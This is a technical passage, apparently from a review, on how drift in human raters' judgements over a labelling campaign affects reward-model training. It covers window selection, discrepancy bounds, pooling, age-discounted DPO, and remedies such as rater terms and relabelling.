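If dependence fades very quickly (large r) and α is 1/2, the excess error shrinks at a rate of about T⁻¹ᐟ⁶, so halving it takes 64 times as many comparisons.

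A project meets the condition if it revises its guideline ten times and then stops, but not if it makes an equally large revision every month forever, because its total drift then grows in proportion to T. The distribution can keep changing, but on average it has to change more and more slowly.

Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound requires an estimate of the discrepancy for a particular target period. Hanneke and Yang's guarantee requires only the two rates, α and r, but it covers the long-run average, so a reward model could be badly wrong for a month after each revision without violating it. A developer also can't check the condition from a finished campaign, since any finite amount of drift is consistent with slower growth later.

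### How far back to look

If drift is gradual, a simple approach is to train on the newest m comparisons and ignore the rest. A larger m reduces random error but brings in older labels. Leaving out constants, the error is about

error(m) = √(d/m) + Δm

Here d measures the complexity of the family of models, and Δ is the largest discrepancy between one comparison's distribution and the next. Over m comparisons, these changes add up to at most Δm. To find the best window, set the derivative to zero:

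−√d / (2m³ᐟ²) + Δ = 0, so m = (√d / 2Δ)²ᐟ³

For a reward model that is a weighted sum of 1,000 fixed features, d is roughly 1,000. If Δ = 10⁻⁷ and annotators make 10,000 comparisons a day, a model's error can change by 0.1 percentage points a day, or 10 points over a campaign of a million comparisons. For these values, the best window is the newest 292,000 comparisons, or about 29 days of data.

| Newest comparisons used | Random error √(d/m) | Drift Δm | Total |
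|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 200,000 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 292,000 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 500,000 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |

Using all the data gives about 0.13, 50% more than the best window. But the developer doesn't need to find the best window exactly, since any window between 200,000 and 500,000 gives a value within 0.007 of the best.

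With the best window, the total error is about 1.9 × (dΔ)¹ᐟ³. If drift is eight times as fast, the error therefore only doubles, and the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length. If Δ is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, the best window is longer than the campaign, so the developer should use all the labels.

The formula also gives a reason to collect labels quickly. If the distribution drifts by a fixed amount per day, doubling the daily number of comparisons halves Δ and lowers the error by about a fifth. But if dependence fades over days, a longer campaign is better, so a project with both problems can't solve them with the same schedule.

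The calculation assumes independent comparisons. If eight dependent comparisons carry only as much information as one independent comparison, d is effectively eight times as large, and both the best window and its error double. A whole neural network can also have a d larger than the number of labels, and the formula is then useful only for showing how the two errors trade off.

Mazzetto and Upfal report that no method can improve on the cube-root rate in the worst case when only a limit on the size of each step is known. Real drift can be easier to handle. In a sequence they construct, every step has size Δ, but the distribution switches back and forth, so no past period is more than Δ from the present. Because the steps don't accumulate, the learner can safely use all the data. Two shifts of raters with slightly different habits, taking turns, would have this effect.

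Discrepancy can also overstate the harm from a small, steady drift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) shows that in linear regression, the extra loss from using an outdated model grows with the square of how far the best model has moved. The logistic loss behaves similarly. If raters now choose response A 73% of the time and a model predicts 70%, its average loss is 0.002 above the minimum. If the model predicts 67%, twice as far off, the extra loss is about 0.008. Slow drift therefore justifies a longer window than a bound based on discrepancy suggests.

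### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

A labelling project doesn't know Δ, so it needs a way to choose the window without it. Mazzetto and Upfal solved this problem, which Hanneke and Yang had posed, for independent data. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the newest record. At each step, it computes the discrepancy between the newest r records and the newest 2r. If the discrepancy is less than four times the random error expected with r records, it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and keeps r. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee.

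The constant can matter. In the example above, with the random error taken as √(d/r), the algorithm never detects the drift. At r = 262,144, the discrepancy is about 0.013, well below the threshold of about 0.25. The algorithm stops at 524,288 labels only because the campaign doesn't have enough for another doubling. The error there is 0.096, close to the best value of 0.088. With four million labels and the same rate of drift, the algorithm would keep 2.1 million of them, and the error would be about 0.23.

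The algorithm also requires the developer to compute a discrepancy, which is hard for neural networks. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) compares trained models instead. Its method would work as follows in a campaign with weekly batches.

1. Train one reward model on the last week, one on the last two weeks, and so on.
2. Test each model on the data of every shorter window, against the model trained on that window.
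3. Reject a window if its model does worse in any of these tests by more than random error would explain.
4. Use the longest window that remains.

They tested the method on electricity demand and on nurse staffing in New York emergency departments. In the staffing problem, relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data. Their method reduced costs by 3% to 64% compared with the alternatives. Patient numbers can change much faster than raters' judgements, so the gains in preference labelling could be smaller. The theory also assumes that batches are independent, which isn't true when the same raters return each week.

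Other researchers have adapted the idea to narrower problems. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) covers how to choose a window for estimating the uncertainty of a model's predictions. If Δ is known, the best window is again proportional to Δ⁻²ᐟ³ and the error to Δ¹ᐟ³. The paper's algorithm comes close to the best trade-off without knowing Δ. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the random error from the data instead of using a worst-case value, which can give a tighter bound. A discrete distribution has separate categories, so a project could use this method to track the shares of "significantly better", "slightly better" and "unsure" ratings.

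### One jump

A guideline revision violates the assumption of small steps. The reversed priority changes a model's error by up to 6 points between one comparison and the next, so Δ would have to be 0.06. The formula then gives a best window of 41 comparisons and an error above 7, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

A better formula for a single jump uses the share of the window that comes from before it. With c labels made since the revision and a window of m labels that includes all of them,

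error(m) = √(d/m) + 0.06 × (1 − c/m)

For d = 1,000 and a million labels in total, the lowest value comes from either the new labels alone or all the labels, never from a window in between. With 250,000 new labels, the value is 0.063 for the new labels alone and 0.077 for all the labels. With 50,000 new labels, the values are 0.141 and 0.089. The two options are equal at about 146,000 new labels, or 15 days of work.

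Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, analyse such breaks for squared loss, where the drift term is squared. The best window can then include a few records from before the break, because they add very little error. In their simulation, the best window length was close to the number of records since the break.

The 15-day figure counts all pairs equally. During those 15 days, a model trained on all the labels would still follow the old priority on most conflicts. If the developer cares mainly about the conflicts, the jump is 60 points instead of 6, and the old labels become harmful much sooner.

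Algorithms that search for a window could miss this jump. With 262,144 labels, Mazzetto and Upfal's threshold is 0.25, far above 0.06. But the developer already knows the date of a guideline change, so doesn't need an algorithm to find it.

### Fatigue that comes and goes

Student raters may tire during exams and recover afterwards. In the earlier example of attention lapses, tiredness lowers the share of labels that favour the better response from 77% to 71%. If exams have this effect on every pair, the error of a model that always picks the better response rises from 23% to 29%. The discrepancy is then 6 points, as large as the full effect of the reversed priority.

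Yet the better response is the same in both periods. Brock and Nagler similarly prove that in linear regression, when only the amount of noise changes, discrepancy rises but the best model stays the same, so old data introduce no bias. In reward models, the ranking also stays the same, but the exact scores change because random picks shrink the fitted differences between them. It also takes nearly twice as many exam-week labels to identify the favoured response with the same confidence. Shortcuts such as picking the longer response, however, can change the ranking itself.

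A window that runs back from the present handles a temporary change badly. Just after the exams, labels from before the exams are the most like those of the coming weeks, but the window can't reach them without including the exam weeks. The general bound allows any weights, so a developer could give the exam weeks little or no weight. Kuznetsov and Mohri describe a case of this kind, in which the chance of each next step depends on the current state. Using only past moments in the same state as the present brings the discrepancy to zero.

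If the campaign ends during the exams, recent labels are a poor guide to the months that follow. Methods that rely most on the newest data would then favour labels from tired annotators over those made carefully.

### Which judgements should count

All of these results take the target period as given. Kuznetsov and Mohri target the next comparison in the sequence, which makes sense when forecasting weather or sales. But a developer uses a reward model to shape a chatbot that people may use for months, rather than to predict the next rater's choice. That rater's circumstances may be temporary, and their choice may not reflect what users will prefer over those months.

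The same change in raters can call for opposite weightings of the labels, depending on the target. When doctors replace general raters on medical questions, a developer who wants medically sound answers would take the doctors as the target and give the earlier labels less weight, while one who wants to know whether patients find an answer clear might target the general raters and give the doctors' labels less weight.

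The same question arises when preferences are collected over time. Raters in June may reject answers that raters in March accepted because they have learned to spot invented citations, because better chatbots have raised their expectations, or because a new manager has told them to be strict. Each change could produce the same discrepancy, but the developer might want to follow the first, follow the second only when judging whether users are satisfied, and ignore the third. Brock and Nagler point out that choosing weights from data requires extra information or assumptions about the target, and here the missing information is partly a decision about whom the chatbot should serve. A developer who decides that the March raters judged better can make March the target, and the same bounds apply.

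## Pooling, discounting or discarding old labels

After choosing whose judgements should count, a developer still has to decide what to do with labels from other periods. Suppose response A beats response B in 80% of early labels and 40% of late ones, and the developer wants the reward model to follow the current raters. If half the labels are early, A wins 60% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted score difference is 0.41 in A's favour, whereas fitting only the current raters' labels would give 0.41 in B's favour. If only a fifth of the labels are early, A wins 48% of the pooled comparisons and B leads by only 0.08. A and B tie when a quarter of the labels are early.

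### What a pooled score means

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley–Terry fit produces when no true scores exist. They show that the fit minimises

average over pairs of KL(observed share ‖ predicted share)

KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and the average weights each pair by how often raters compared it. If some set of scores reproduces every observed probability, a flexible enough model with enough data will learn it. Otherwise, the model will learn the scores that minimize the average divergence.

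Pooling does no harm if only the pairs changed during the campaign. If the judgements changed, a pair's pooled share depends on when raters saw it. Suppose early raters prefer A to B and B to C, each 80% of the time. Among late raters, both shares fall to 40%, and C beats A 69% of the time. Raters compare A with B only early, A with C only late, and B with C equally often in both periods. In the pooled data, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 69% of the time.

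No rater held these circular preferences, and no set of scores can reproduce them. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank A narrowly ahead of C, with B last, but the late raters would rank C first and A last.

Pukdee and colleagues also state that the Bradley–Terry model is right if the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Pooling can break this condition even if it holds within each period. If early raters chose long responses over short ones and late raters did the reverse, a rejected response in the pooled data is more likely to be short when the chosen one is long.

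Collecting more data does not correct the Bradley–Terry model's misfit. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumptions held and 6.6 points when the researchers deliberately violated them.

A pooled score can still be useful after a change in judgement. The pooled share of labels for A always lies between the early and late shares, so if most annotators preferred A in both periods, the pooled majority is also for A, though the size of the preference is inaccurate. Pooling also suits a developer who wants the average opinion over the whole campaign, as long as the number of labels from each period is proportional to the weight that period should have.

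### Growing batches already favour the recent past

In most campaigns, the number of comparisons in each batch reflects hiring and budgets. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first seven batches hold about 20% of the 1,418,091 comparisons, and the last three hold about 45%. The average comparison is therefore 3.7 weeks older than the final batch, compared with 6.5 weeks if all 14 batches had been the same size.

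This growth gives some protection against an early change but little against a late one. Suppose a campaign of the same shape includes A and B in every batch in proportion to its size. If the raters' view changes after the seventh batch, A's pooled share is 48% and the model matches their current view. If the change comes a week later, A's share is 51% and the model matches their old view, even though six of the 14 weeks came after the change. A project whose batches shrink towards the end, perhaps because money runs out, would give the most weight to its oldest labels.

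### What developers have done with old labels

Stiennon and colleagues pooled all their labels in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023, adding fresh comparisons before each round of tuning. It also mixed in public preference data from other organisations and observed no harm from it.

Meta tried discarding old data at another stage of that project. It trained the third version of the chatbot only on responses sampled from the second, and the new version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem. The discarded data were model responses rather than human comparisons, but the newest comparisons can also lack examples of a skill or topic.

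For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available in each round, but used mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Meta preferred the latest batches because their responses were closer to what the current model would write. This reason would apply even if the raters had never changed.

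A more recent account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), comes from a Meta project that builds chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained each reward model on all the data up to a dated batch, then measured its accuracy on every batch. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model got right, using comparisons in which raters judged replies in existing conversations.

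| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The models got 56% to 62% of a batch right before it joined the training data, not far above chance, and at least 72% afterwards. Adding later batches did not make the models worse on earlier ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments.

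The table is good evidence that old and new labels did not conflict on a large scale, but weaker evidence that raters judged the same way throughout. Each batch came after a change of chatbot, so a reward model with 70 billion parameters could have learned to recognise each version's style and fitted each version's labels separately. A conflict over a few per cent of pairs would also barely move these averages. The project adjusted its guidelines when the twelfth version of the chatbot overused emojis, and such a rule affects only pairs in which one response has more emojis than the other.

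The clearest case for pooling comes from simulations in which the judge cannot change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a large fixed reward model in place of human raters and ran four rounds of data collection and training. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, with responses from the latest language model. Training a reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than training it on the latest round alone or on a sample of that size drawn from all rounds.

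The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round, so the benefit came mostly from having more data rather than older data. Wolf and colleagues used small models (the reward models had 70 to 160 million parameters), and the benefit may differ in size for large ones. But the result supports keeping old labels when only the responses drift during a campaign.

### Discounting labels by age

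A middle course is to keep every label but give less weight to older ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of DPO that does this. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on the time t:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x, t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

The developer wants the scores at the present time, T, but has labels only from earlier periods. The method fits the present scores to all of them and shrinks the loss on each comparison according to its age:

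loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) ln σ(r(x, chosen, T) − r(x, rejected, T))

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. A comparison from the most recent period has a weight of 1, one from the period before has a weight of γ, and one from two periods back has a weight of γ². With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 periods. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary pooling.

As in ordinary DPO, the score comes from the language model itself:

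r(x, y, T) = τ ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that is the same for both responses

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and τ controls how far π may move from π₀. The last term cancels in the comparison. A developer could put the same weights into the loss for a separate reward model.

Suppose the campaign in the example of A and B has 100 equal periods. With ordinary pooling, the model ranks B first only once 75 of them have passed since the change. Discounting reduces this to 27 periods with γ = 0.95 and 14 with γ = 0.9. The length of a period matters as much as γ. For Llama 2's 14 weekly batches, a discount of 0.95 a week would have cut the first seven batches' share of the total weight only from 20% to 15%.

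Discounting also reduces precision. With γ = 0.95, the 100 periods give about as much information as 39 periods at full weight. Choosing a window involves the same trade-off between random error and drift.

### The error bound and its assumptions

Son and colleagues bound the shortfall in expected reward, at time T, between the model they train and the best available one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

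d × √B / n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and B limits the total distance the true weights move during the campaign. The result uses γ = 1 − √(B / dT), so the discount is heavier when drift is faster. The proof adds a learning error, which comes from limited data, to a tracking error, which comes from labels made under older weights.

The bound requires several assumptions:

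- The language model chooses between responses using a weighted sum of known features, and both the weights and the features have limited size.
- Only one set of weights corresponds to the best model in each period.
- The developer knows B.
- The starting model's responses vary in every feature, so that the data can reveal every weight.
- Every period contains at least a minimum and at most a maximum number of comparisons.

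One factor in the full bound is the square root of the ratio between the maximum and the minimum. For batches as uneven as Llama 2's, that square root is nearly 7.

If B stays fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the usual four times for data without drift. If raters change at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to the length of the campaign, and the bound grows as more data arrive. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n, so this guarantee, like Hanneke and Yang's, requires drift to slow down.

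### Experiments with artificial drift

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. The simplest experiment had 100 periods with 20 comparisons each. The true weights stayed fixed for the first third of the periods, rotated to a new setting during the second third, and stayed there for the rest. Discounting kept accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. Keeping only the latest 33 periods eventually did as well as discounting but took more training steps. Longer windows, which included conflicting labels, did worse.

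The other experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one, Son and colleagues took survey answers from different countries and gradually shifted the labels from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Discounting predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, and ordinary DPO about 55%.

Another set of experiments used 10,000 comparisons, labelled by one reward model before a chosen date and by a different one after it. The experiments varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%. Discounting did about as well as ordinary DPO when the share was 70% or less. Its advantage grew to as much as 20 percentage points when nearly every preference reversed and the change came late. In a third set of experiments, the labels moved from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, and discounting gained more than 10 points when the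 shift was gradual.

These results show that the method works on the problem it was designed for, but real drift is probably much milder. In the earlier example, reversing the priority of helpfulness and caution affected only 10% of pairs, and in the 2024 votes on Chatbot Arena the stronger model's win rate did not change. With drift that mild, discounting would probably do little for overall accuracy, though it might still help on the few comparisons that a revision affects. It also did no harm when Son and colleagues tested it on data without drift.

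The design favours discounting in two ways. In the experiments on a sudden shift from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues set γ using the true date of the change, which a developer facing unknown drift would not know. A developer who did know the date could simply drop the earlier labels, but the experiments with language models do not compare discounting with that option.

### When discounting backfires

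Discounting by age assumes that newer labels are closer to what the developer wants. Suppose careful raters choose A over B 80% of the time, but in the last 20 of 100 periods the raters are tired and pick at random in 40% of comparisons, which lowers A's share to 68%. The correct score difference is 1.39. Ordinary pooling gives 1.24, and discounting by a factor of 0.95 per period gives 0.96, because nearly two thirds of the weight falls on the tired periods. If the raters had relied on a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, discounting could also have reversed the ranking.

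The same problem can arise with careful raters. In the kidney study, many people came to rely more on a single feature, perhaps because they had reflected on their choices or perhaps to save effort. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average, or neither. Discounting old labels always gives more weight to the later preference.

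Discounting can almost erase topics that raters covered only at the start. If a campaign collected 1,000 comparisons about legal advice in its first ten periods and none afterwards, a discount of 0.95 per period leaves them, after 100 periods, with the total weight of about eight new comparisons. Discarding the old labels would remove the topic. A large network might still fit the discounted comparisons if trained for long enough, but Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

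Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to measure this kind of loss, called "connectivity", which is low when the training comparisons provide little information about some difference in scores that matters for the test comparisons. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one general-purpose test set. Data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness project had a connectivity of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and gave 74.0% accuracy. Reddit comparisons had a connectivity of 15.1 × 10⁻⁴ and gave 78.4%, even though the fitted score differences were smaller. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could calculate connectivity with and without the old labels before deciding whether to drop them.

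A withdrawn guideline causes a different failure. Suppose raters choose A 80% of the time under the original guideline and 20% of the time under a revision in force from period 61 to period 90. The project then restores the original for the last ten periods. Pooling all the labels gives A a share of 62%. Discounting at 0.95 per period gives 52%, because it puts more weight on the 30 periods under the revision than on the 60 before them. Using only labels made under the original guideline, both before and after the revision, gives 80%.

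Son and colleagues suggest an extension that would help with some of these cases. A developer could choose any period as the target and discount both earlier and later labels by their distance from it. A project that trusts its March raters more than its June raters could then centre the weights on March.

### Other remedies and the records they need

All these remedies depend on what the project stored with each comparison.

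| Remedy | What the project needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting by age | Date | Newer labels may be worse |
| Rater and period terms | Rater, date, and raters who work in several periods | Covers only the features in the model |
| Guideline version as an input | Version in force for each label | Misses unrecorded instructions |
| Relabelling a sample | Full prompt and both responses | Cost of new labels |
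| Inferring preferences from examples | Recent comparisons, perhaps with response times | Little evidence so far |

Rater and period terms let a developer correct old labels instead of shrinking them. If the drift concerns length, for example, the model could be

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + (aᵣ + bₜ) × Δlength)

where aᵣ is rater r's extra taste for length and bₜ is the extra taste in period t. Suppose A is one unit longer than B, and the fall in its share from 80% to 40% is entirely due to a change in bₜ. That change is −1.79. An old pair that split 50–50, with one response a unit longer than the other, should now go to the longer response only 14% of the time. The model makes this correction without any new labels for that pair, and the old label still contributes everything it says about accuracy or tone.

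When using the reward model, the developer sets bₜ to its value in the target period and aᵣ to the average over raters. A change in any feature the developer did not list still ends up in r.

Giving the model the guideline version as an input is more flexible, because a large network can learn which comparisons a revision affects. When using the model, the developer always supplies the current version. Labels made under an old rule then help the model learn what the rules have in common. If an earlier guideline were restored, it would keep its original version number, so the earliest labels would count in full again.

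Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt in their survey data, but this did not meaningfully improve on ordinary DPO. The result is some reason for caution, though the test was harder than the guideline case in one respect, because the model had to predict preferences at a time step that never appeared in training. A current guideline would appear in training as soon as raters had used it. Putting the guideline's text in the prompt might work better than a bare number, but the experiment did not test this.

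A developer can relabel a sample without knowing dates or rater identities, as long as the project kept the full text of each comparison. If the developer had a million old labels from the earlier example of a reversed priority, labels made under the new guideline would match the old ones on about 32% of conflicts and 68% of other pairs with equally strong preferences. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 200 conflicts, enough to make this difference obvious. The developer could then relabel or remove the 100,000 conflicts and keep the other 900,000 labels at full weight.

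A newer proposal, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), avoids retraining by having the model infer current preferences from example comparisons in its input. A developer would update it by swapping in recent examples. The paper shows in theory that adding the rater's response time makes it possible to identify the underlying reward. Drift could also affect response times, because raters often get faster with practice. If a model treats a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference, experienced raters will appear more certain than they are.

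A developer can choose between these remedies by training a reward model with each one and testing them all on comparisons made after the training data ended. One label per test pair may be too noisy for this. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair in one experiment. Training raised their reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59% to 60% when they scored it against one randomly chosen label per pair. The test also favours the remedy that most closely matches the test raters. If those raters are tired, discounting old labels may score best while doing the most damage, so the test labels should come from rested raters working under the current guideline.
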